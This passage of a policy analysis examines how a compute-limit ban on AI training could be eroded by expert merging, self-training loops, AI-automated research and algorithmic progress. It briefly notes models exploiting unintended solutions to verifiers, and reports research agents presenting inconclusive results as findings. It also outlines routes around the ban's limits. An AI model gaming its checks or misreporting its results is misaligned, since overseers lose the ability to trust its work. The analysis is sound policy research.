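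This matters for a ban because no single run has to be large. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then makes forty copies and trains each with another 10^23. Training each copy takes no more than 10^24 FLOP in total, including the original run, and no later step exceeds the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. Together, the runs use 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as it took to train gpt-oss-120B, not counting whatever the router needs. Whether this counts as one run or forty-one depends on how the law defines a run.

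The total probably overstates what the developer would gain. Each of the forty copies learns only from its own subject during training, and all of them start from a general model that was itself trained under the cap. FlexOlmo tested a small number of experts, so its result is also weak evidence of how forty would perform. Still, merging avoids one weakness of a loose collection, because all the experts start with the same general abilities. They add specialized ability to a model that is already broad. A developer under a ban could also use an existing open model as the starting point, as long as each addition stayed within the limit on post-training.

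### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A patchwork of narrow systems might have no owner and no release date, so it might not get the testing that a laboratory can give a single new model before release. Tomašev and colleagues suggest judging the network as a whole. It would count as general if its agents routinely solved tasks that none could solve alone, across enough fields. Observers could look for early signs by tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete and how often new combinations produce new abilities. They could also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which might act as a lasting core.

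The requirement that no member could do the task alone is awkward to apply. Observers would have to give each agent the group's entire budget and tools and check whether it still failed. If they skipped this step, they might mistake the effect of a larger budget for collective intelligence. The test could also miss the case that seems most likely under a ban, in which one very capable general model handles most of the reasoning and calls on narrow systems for the rest. That network could perform nearly any task people routinely perform, even if its central model could do most of them alone.

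Tomašev and colleagues also allow that general ability may accumulate gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, so observers would have to rely on trends. A sudden jump is also possible if somebody connects a better orchestrator to agents that are already running. The new orchestrator could be an existing model with new instructions, in which case a compute cap would have no training run to prohibit.

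## Using a system's output to train its successor

In distillation, a student model mostly learns what its teachers could already do. A scaffold leaves the model unchanged, so a hard problem takes as much computation the tenth time as the first. Developers can get around both limits by combining the two methods. They run a model in a scaffold until it solves problems it couldn't solve in one attempt, keep the solutions that a verifier accepts, and train the model on them. They then put the improved model back into the scaffold, where it can solve somewhat harder problems, and repeat the process.

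### AlphaZero and iterated amplification

The clearest success of this loop is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Its neural network took a board position and output a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The program played millions of games against itself, starting from random play. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the winner of each game, and the improved network made later searches stronger.

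The finished program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale used in chess. Without any search, the network had a rating of 3,055, nearly as strong as the original AlphaGo, which needed search to reach 3,144 when it beat the European champion in 2015. Training had therefore enabled the network to do in a single pass roughly what an entire system had done two years earlier.

AlphaZero followed within months and used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Board games suit the method unusually well because the rules determine the winner and the program always has an opponent of its own strength.

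Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked out a similar scheme for tasks that have no such referee. In iterated amplification and distillation, a person H answers a hard question with the help of many copies of a model A, each of which handles a smaller question. Developers train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and the person then works with copies of the new model:

A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n)))

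Christiano's purpose was safety, since the model would learn only from answers that a person had assembled and could endorse. He later cited AlphaGo Zero as an example of the same structure, where search replaces the person and the copies. In 2018, he and two colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A short program stood in for the person, and the model learned to answer hard questions without being shown the correct answers.

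Toy problems don't test the two most important assumptions, which are that hard questions can be split into pieces that are easy on their own and that small errors don't build up from one round to the next. Under a ban, developers would use versions in which a scaffold does most of the person's work, so a bad split or an early error could go unnoticed unless a verifier caught it.

### One round with a language model

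Eric Zelikman and colleagues described an early version for language models in 2022, called STaR. With invented but realistic numbers, a round of a similar loop could go like this:

1. The developer collects 100,000 mathematics problems with known answers.
2. A model with 32 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at each problem, writing 5,000 tokens per attempt.
3. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and discards the wrong attempts. It also discards most of the right attempts at easy problems, which would otherwise crowd out the hard ones, and keeps an average of two solutions per problem.
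4. The developer fine-tunes the model on these 200,000 solutions. STaR went back to the original model each time, to avoid overfitting.
5. The new model tries all the problems again, including those that the old one failed 64 times.

Step 2 produces 32 billion tokens and takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Step 4 trains on one billion tokens and takes about 1.9 × 10^20. In general, if the model makes k attempts at each problem and the developer keeps m of them,

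inference / training = 2k / 6m = k / 3m

which is about 11 here. Fifty rounds would use about 10^23 FLOP for inference, which the MIRI draft doesn't cap, and 9.6 × 10^21 for training. The training for all fifty rounds together would stay just under the threshold for monitoring. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could in principle do everything in about three months, though generating text usually makes poorer use of the chips than training does.

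Scher and colleagues anticipated loops by including reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play" in their definition of a training run, so a regulator could treat the fifty rounds as one run. But if the developer returns to the original model each time, the final model has been through just one round of fine-tuning, and the other 49 rounds contributed only text.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, typically updates the weights on every attempt, right or wrong, so by the same formulas training takes three times as many FLOP as generation. DeepSeek's experiment with a 32B model, for example, involved over five million attempts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, the training took about 10^22 FLOP, around the monitoring threshold and a tenth of the draft's limit on post-training. With either method, the loop stays within the ban's limits, at least for models of this size.

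### Gains from round to round

In January 2025, Microsoft researchers published rStar-Math, which ran four rounds of training with a 7B mathematics model. In each round, a search explored many partial solutions, and a second small model scored the steps.

| Round | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without search | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 46.7% |
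| 4 | 89.4% | 50.0% |

The first two rounds brought most of the gain, but not all of that gain came from the loop. A much larger model, with 236 billion parameters, generated the training data for round 1, so that round was ordinary distillation. The scores after the first row also include the search. The jump in round 2 came largely from a better model for scoring steps.

Another of the developers' figures supports compounding more directly. The team had verified solutions to about 60% of its 747,000 training problems after the first round and about 90% after the fourth. Each model produced training examples that the previous one couldn't, although the team also allowed more attempts at the remaining problems in the last round.

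DeepMind's AlphaProof used the proof checker Lean as its verifier and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. For difficult problems, it generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original. This counts as a training run under the MIRI draft's definition, though a user would call it working on a problem for a few days.

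The gains can also stop almost at once. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tried a loop much like STaR. Several rounds helped with mathematics, but on programming problems nearly all the gain came in the first round. A second round made the model worse on new problems, probably because there were too few problems to learn from.

Developers can run such a loop without any training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold, and the system keeps the versions that do well on programming benchmarks. Its developers reported that the share of tasks it solved in a sample from SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying model.

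### What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

A model that trains on its own successes might only become more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems at least once.

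An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. On average, it solves 5% of them in a single attempt, but about 99% at least once in 100 attempts. Training raises its chance to 60% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. The trained model now solves 48% on average in a single attempt, but never more than 80% however many attempts it gets.

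Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation differed because a student model could learn new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

If this holds generally, the loop would stop producing gains under a ban once training had drawn out everything the last legal base model could produce in a large number of attempts. A scaffold with a good verifier can already get most of that from the unimproved model, with more compute per answer.

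Critics have challenged the finding. One group, mostly at Microsoft, argued in 2025 that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes get one right by luck. When the group counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead over the base models. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code, and reported that it solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt.

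Others change the order or difficulty of the training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. In a related method from Amani and colleagues (2025), the developer shows the model the first part of a correct solution and has it finish the rest, then shows less and less as training continues. This gives the algorithm successes to reinforce where the model would otherwise have none. But the method needs a correct solution to start from, so it wouldn't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

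Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, but experiments can detect only the solutions that turn up within a few hundred attempts. Suppose a problem has five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the model solves the long problem about a third of the time. Training has then made the model able to solve a problem that it almost never solved before, without teaching it any new step.

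So the loop could greatly extend the length of the tasks a model can complete even if Yue and colleagues are right about individual lines of reasoning. That seems most likely in programming and mathematics, where long problems often split into shorter ones that a program can check. It is less likely where a solution needs an idea that the base model hardly ever produces.

### Training on unchecked answers

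Without a verifier, the loop can make a model worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model in a series learns only from the previous one's text, rare material disappears first, and eventually the output turns into nonsense. This effect, called "model collapse", is fairly easy to avoid. Later experiments found that models stayed stable when developers added the generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it, and a ban would leave the human text available.

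Wrong answers are hard to keep out of the training data when the correct ones aren't known. In 2022, Google researchers dealt with this by treating a model's most common answer to each question as correct. Training their largest model on the reasoning behind those answers raised its score on school mathematics problems from 74% to 82%. The method works as long as the most common answer is usually right.

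R-Zero, a 2025 system, shows the difficulty with repeatedly training a model on its own output. One copy of a model invents problems, another tries to solve them, and a majority vote supplies the answers for training. After three rounds, an 8B model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 49% to 55%. But over the same rounds, the problems became harder and the share of training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

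An imperfect verifier can still produce increasingly accurate training sets if its mistakes are random. When the model is right 5% of the time, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones produces a training set that is only about half correct. If training brings the model up to 50%, the next training set is 95% correct. But the model may instead learn what gets past the verifier. If the verifier comes to accept half of the wrong answers, a model that is right 50% of the time produces a training set that is only 67% correct. This is a practical worry because current models tend to exploit unintended solutions despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, as Scher and colleagues point out.

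For work such as management or legal strategy, developers often use another model as the judge, and training rewards whatever output that model rates highly. Training successors on a system's output is therefore likely to widen the performance gap between work that can be checked and work that can't.

### Existing models as AI researchers

A second loop could do more for general ability. If existing models can find ways to make training cheaper or more effective, each legal training run would produce a more capable model, including at tasks with no verifier. The models doing the research would use only inference.

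Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for inference on them to substantially advance superintelligence. They leave this inference uncapped partly for that reason. They say it is much harder to check that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research than to check that nobody is training a new one.

A year later, Anthropic published figures that make their assumption look rather dated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's R&D Automation Index rates its research and development work from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level on 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads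 a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March, which would make the rise faster. None of the measured work reached AL5. AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

The company reported these numbers itself, from its own messages and documents. They also measure who does the work, not how much faster the research goes. A team might hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and speed up very little if the remaining tasks take most of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, cites a public benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which models went from reproducing about 20% of published research results in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful preparation for research, but someone else has already made the hard choices.

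METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release.

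The most informative independent test suggests that models still do research poorly when left alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

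The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the inconclusive results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

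Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in much the same way, so the harness probably wasn't the main problem. A ban starting in December 2026 would leave a stronger model than either of these in service.

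The designers of a ban should also consider work other than writing good papers, however. Much of the work of making training more efficient is easy to check by testing whether a model reaches the same error with less computation. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of small language models. They also note OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model, which the 81-page document on the models' safety doesn't mention. The assumption of August 2025 therefore no longer holds for engineering and optimisation, though it still holds fairly well for deciding what to investigate and judging whether the result is any good.

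### How strongly the research loop feeds itself

Faster research leads to an accelerating loop only if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a product of three numbers:

r × e₁ × e₂ > 1

The parameter r is the percentage gain in training efficiency that eventually results from 1% more research effort, counting people, AI and experiments together. The parameter e₁ is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and e₂ is how strongly AI capability responds to more efficient training. If their product is above 1, progress accelerates even when nobody adds researchers or computers. If it is below 1, the feedback fades.

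They set r at about 1, because research effort and efficiency have grown at similar rates. They set e₂ at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point of capability raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

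At 9% the product is about 0.59. An initial improvement leads to another 59% as large, then 59% of that, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the original. The boost is substantial but finite. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and think the response has been growing, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The 9% also rests on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which vary widely. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its Mythos Preview model.

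Some of the gains may also be temporary. Suppose two processes each take half of the computation used in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computation by a factor of ten reduces the total to 55% of the original, and eliminating it reduces the total only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with AI helping most where results are easy to check. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms but not much better at other work in the economy.

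A ban would weaken the loop at two points. Experiments use a great deal of computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Small experiments would remain legal, but some improvements appear only at large scale, and algorithms have historically improved as computation has grown.

The ban would also break the link between better methods and better AI researchers. Without a ban, a company uses an improved method to train a stronger model, which then helps find the next improvement. Under a ban, the best AI researcher would be the last frontier model, and a new model trained within the limit would start out weaker. If the frontier model took 10^26 FLOP, training would have to become a hundred times more efficient before a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match it. Until then,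 better methods would improve the AI researchers only through better scaffolds and permitted post-training. However, the old models would keep working on better methods, and the draft doesn't limit how many copies can run.

This would also undermine the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues think governments can monitor the ban on dangerous research partly because so few people have the skills for it, probably only thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors can interview them, and whistleblowers can come forward. Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its own research and engineering. A small group with a similar model and enough chips would need far fewer skilled people to do the banned research.

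## How fast cheaper training erodes a fixed compute limit

As long as people or AI agents continue to research training methods, a legal training run produces a more capable model each year. This is usually called algorithmic progress, though it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Researchers measure it as the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls in a year. The measure excludes faster chips, which make each FLOP cheaper but don't change how many FLOP a run takes. Faster chips therefore make a limit harder to enforce without changing what a legal run can achieve.

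*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared later image recognition programs with AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. However, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that choosing an easy performance target instead of a difficult one could change this estimate about tenfold.

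### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for over 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for their error in predicting text:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and Y is the year. Y₀ is a reference year, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The two exponential factors show how much the error falls each year for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The team calculated from these that the computation needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, so it falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. People usually round this to 3.

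The estimate is popular but uncertain, and it covers only pretraining. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which they don't. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

In December 2025 a team led by the same researcher tried to measure ability more broadly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale using the formula

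score = σ(s × (C − H))

where C is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The team then related capability to training computation F:

C = k × log F + q

Here q is the quality of the developer's methods and data, and k is how much capability rises when only computation increases. The yearly rise in q divided by k is the extra computation that would have produced the same rise.

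Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten times the computation adds 0.5 to a model's capability and better methods add 0.39 a year. A year of better methods then adds as much capability as using 10^(0.39/0.5), or about six, times the computation. If ten times the computation adds only 0.25, the same improvement is equivalent to using 36 times the computation. The estimate therefore depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability rises with computation, and which the team had to work out from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The team's main estimate was that better methods are equivalent to multiplying computation by 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50. Other ways of estimating this gave 10 and 20.

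The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, who is also the first author of MIRI's draft agreement. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. The computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 in an average using his own weights. Individual lines ranged from about 2 to 30,000, so he treats these figures cautiously. Overall, he expects a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

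Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticised the method because of this very wide spread. He also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. But he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for the quantity Scher was measuring. Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

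### Catching up and advancing

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that another has already reached. It is harder to measure how far improved methods raise the highest capability available for a given amount of computation. Catching up is usually faster because later developers know the result is possible, often know roughly how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's output.

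The first model to reach a given score may also have used more computation than necessary. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the computation. That difference is too large to come from a week of improvement in training methods.

Distillation probably accounts for a substantial part of the difference, but nobody knows how much, because developers rarely disclose whether they used it. Epoch AI's early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation, not counting the teacher's. But Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main analysis and still found fast progress.

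Distillation and reasoning training together could explain most of the gap between 3 and 16 times a year. Suppose developers adopt both over two years, with distillation giving a one-time fivefold saving and reasoning training a one-time tenfold saving. A fall of 16 times a year compounds to 256 times over two years. Dividing that by the combined 50-fold saving leaves a factor of about 5, or 2.3 times a year. This calculation is rough because both savings vary by benchmark.

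Scher also compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3 appeared seven and a half months later and did better on most tests with about a tenth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about 40-fold a year. Qwen3 did better partly because it reasons at greater length, which makes it more expensive to run despite its smaller size. But the two base models, before post-training, were also close in ability, so better pretraining accounts for much of the reduction, though text written by older models may have contributed to it.

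### The erosion calculation

If a capability first took F FLOP and the computation needed falls r times a year, it fits under a limit of M FLOP after

t = log(F / M) / log r

years. Suppose the first model with some capability took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The requirement has to fall 500-fold to fit under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, and 50,000-fold to fit under 10^22, where monitoring begins.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Years to reach 10^24 | Years to reach 10^22 |
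|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 1.5 | 2.6 |

These periods start when somebody first reaches the capability, which may be well before the ban takes effect. MIRI allowed for a delay of one or two years when it chose the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit after two years would match a run with nine times the compute using 2025 methods. If efficiency grows 16-fold each year, it would match a run with 256 times the compute, or 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

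A regulator could lower the limit to keep pace, but a 16-fold reduction each year would take it from 10^24 to 10^22 in about 20 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computation over time, or monitor a great deal of it from the start.

If a ban leaves existing models in service, matching an old capability is mostly a proliferation problem. Going beyond the last frontier model could lead to AGI, but the rates for catching up are a poor guide to progress beyond that model because they partly reflect distillation from better models. Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take, but if it were 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, that requirement would have to fall 10,000-fold to fit under the limit. This would take 8.4 years if the required compute fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 5.1 years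 if it fell by a factor of 6.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations assume that progress would continue at the same rate under a ban. The estimates come from a period when the computation used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and a ban would end that growth.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best reason to expect a slowdown. They took a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and removed improvements made since 2017 to see how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements had cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to about 76,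 far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. When they trained larger models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and text multiplies this by 3.7, a factor that also grows with scale, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,400-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

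A developer who switched to transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to make algorithmic progress every year when compared with LSTMs. If the developer had stopped adding chips, the apparent progress would have stopped too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a budget of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of improvements may have been worth only a factor of 20, or 1.35 a year. A 500-fold fall would take about 21 years at that rate.

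But the MIRI limit is a hundred million times larger than that budget. Someone training at the limit could use 77 times the computation in the 2023 calculation and would keep every advantage the transformer has at that size. The ban would remove only the further gains from growing beyond the limit.

The conclusion also goes well beyond what the experiments tested. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the trend had to be extended over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with training data, and they covered innovations only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

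Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data matters more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models with every combination of published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data was worth a factor of 12 and the newest methods a factor of 3.7. Better data can help without a larger run, so a cap on training wouldn't obviously stop this kind of progress. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. Most of their datasets were also selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much people can improve it.

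A more direct test is to compare models trained with about the same amount of computation. GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, each used roughly a third of the MIRI limit. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI estimates that this improvement is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 2 to 5 each year. OpenAI may have used larger models to train gpt-oss-20b. If so, some of the gain depended on computation that a ban would prohibit.

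Other comparisons give a slower rate. Patel and Han's best combination improved on the 2019 one by a factor of 1.57 a year. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looked at nanochat, a small model that matched GPT-2 seven years later at about 1/600 of the cost. He attributes a factor of 5 to better learning algorithms, 8 to better data, and the rest to cheaper hardware and better use of it. Only the first two reduce the FLOP needed, by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At these rates, a 500-fold fall would take 12 to 14 years.

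These models are very small and had little of the post-training that produced much of the recent progress, so the rates are probably too low for a ban at 10^24. A 2- to 3-fold fall each year seems a reasonable guess for going beyond existing models, so the 500-fold fall would take six to nine years. Catching up would be faster as long as there were better models to learn from.

### Computation needed for research

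A cap could also slow progress by preventing the experiments that lead to better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation the original research had needed. Limiting each project to the computation used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computation, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model.

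Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Even the two changes that depended most on scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla result, could have been discovered under the MIRI draft's limit. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the draft would leave unmonitored. The largest run in the Chinchilla research trained 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, which would have been legal with approval.

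But the list counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer, so half the innovations may account for much more or less than half the progress. Barnett also counted only published experiments, leaving out failures and much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and validate, which makes progress without large computers seem less likely.

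The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because inventing a method can take little compute even when proving its value takes a lot. Under a ban, nobody would need to show that a method works at 10^26 FLOP, since nobody could legally train at that scale. Some methods might go unnoticed because they look useless in small models, as reasoning training probably would have in GPT-2.

The computation used to develop each innovation is also growing, by a factor of about 2.5 a year in Barnett's data, and by 2028 a typical project that trains models would use 10^24 FLOP. But that total covers all of a project's experiments, and the MIRI limit applies to each run. Researchers with less computation would also use it more carefully and might concentrate on methods that need little of it, which are the methods that would weaken a cap. For this reason Barnett wants caps combined with other legal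 measures, and the MIRI draft restricts the research itself.

### A method that needs far less computation

The rates so far describe gradual improvement of roughly the same kind of model. A completely different method could make a compute limit useless much more suddenly. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that will not depend on training data for its abilities and will need very little computation to go from a blank start to AGI.

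The strongest argument for this possibility is the human brain. A 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match what the brain does. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person reaches adult competence with roughly

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

This happens to equal the MIRI limit. People also learn from far less text than a language model does, so general intelligence doesn't seem to require the large amounts of data and computation that current methods use.

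But a baby's brain doesn't start blank. Evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to find an equally good starting point. Carlsmith's estimate is also very uncertain, and if the brain needed 100 times as much computation, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. Even if a method as efficient as the brain's exists, researchers have tried for decades to find more brain-like ways of learning, and the approach that produced broad ability was a large neural network trained on enormous amounts of text.

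Byrnes also thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have made training language models only about ten times more efficient since 2018. To him this suggests, though he admits the evidence is weak, that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. If so, the current approach has little room left to improve under a cap, but a new one could become efficient soon after somebody found it. There is no good way to predict when that would happen, and the yearly rates in the table don't help.

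### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying the yearly fall in required training compute by the gains from distillation and scaffolds may not be valid. For example, if methods improve threefold a year for two years, distillation saves a factor of five, and a scaffold is worth another factor of five on some task, the product is 9 × 5 × 5, or 225. By this calculation, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2.25 × 10^26.

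In experiments, combined gains have been smaller than the product of the separate gains. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have given a 21.7-fold gain if they multiplied, but together they gave a 7.9-fold gain. In Patel and Han's experiments, multiplying the separate gains from methods and data gives 44-fold over six years, while the measured combined gain of 1.57 times a year gives 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, both combined gains are about 70% of what multiplication predicts. If the same held for the 225-fold gain, the real gain would be about 44-fold. Nobody has measured this percentage for distillation and scaffolds, though, and they might combine better or worse.

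Some of the yearly estimates already include some of the other gains. Scher's data contains distilled models, so multiplying his 16 or 60 by a further factor for distillation would count distillation twice. He also used scores from reasoning models at their highest setting, so his estimates include some of the benefit of longer inference. Ho, Denain and colleagues used some published scores from different scaffolds, so part of their 6 may come from scaffolds. The 2024 figure of 3 has the least overlap because it covers only pretraining error.

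Distillation and any single scaffold are also largely one-time gains, while the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a given capability compounds. If that compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, a further fivefold reduction brings a capability under the limit about a year and a half sooner. If it falls by a factor of 6, the same reduction brings it under less than eleven months sooner.

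## What a legal definition of the ban would have to count

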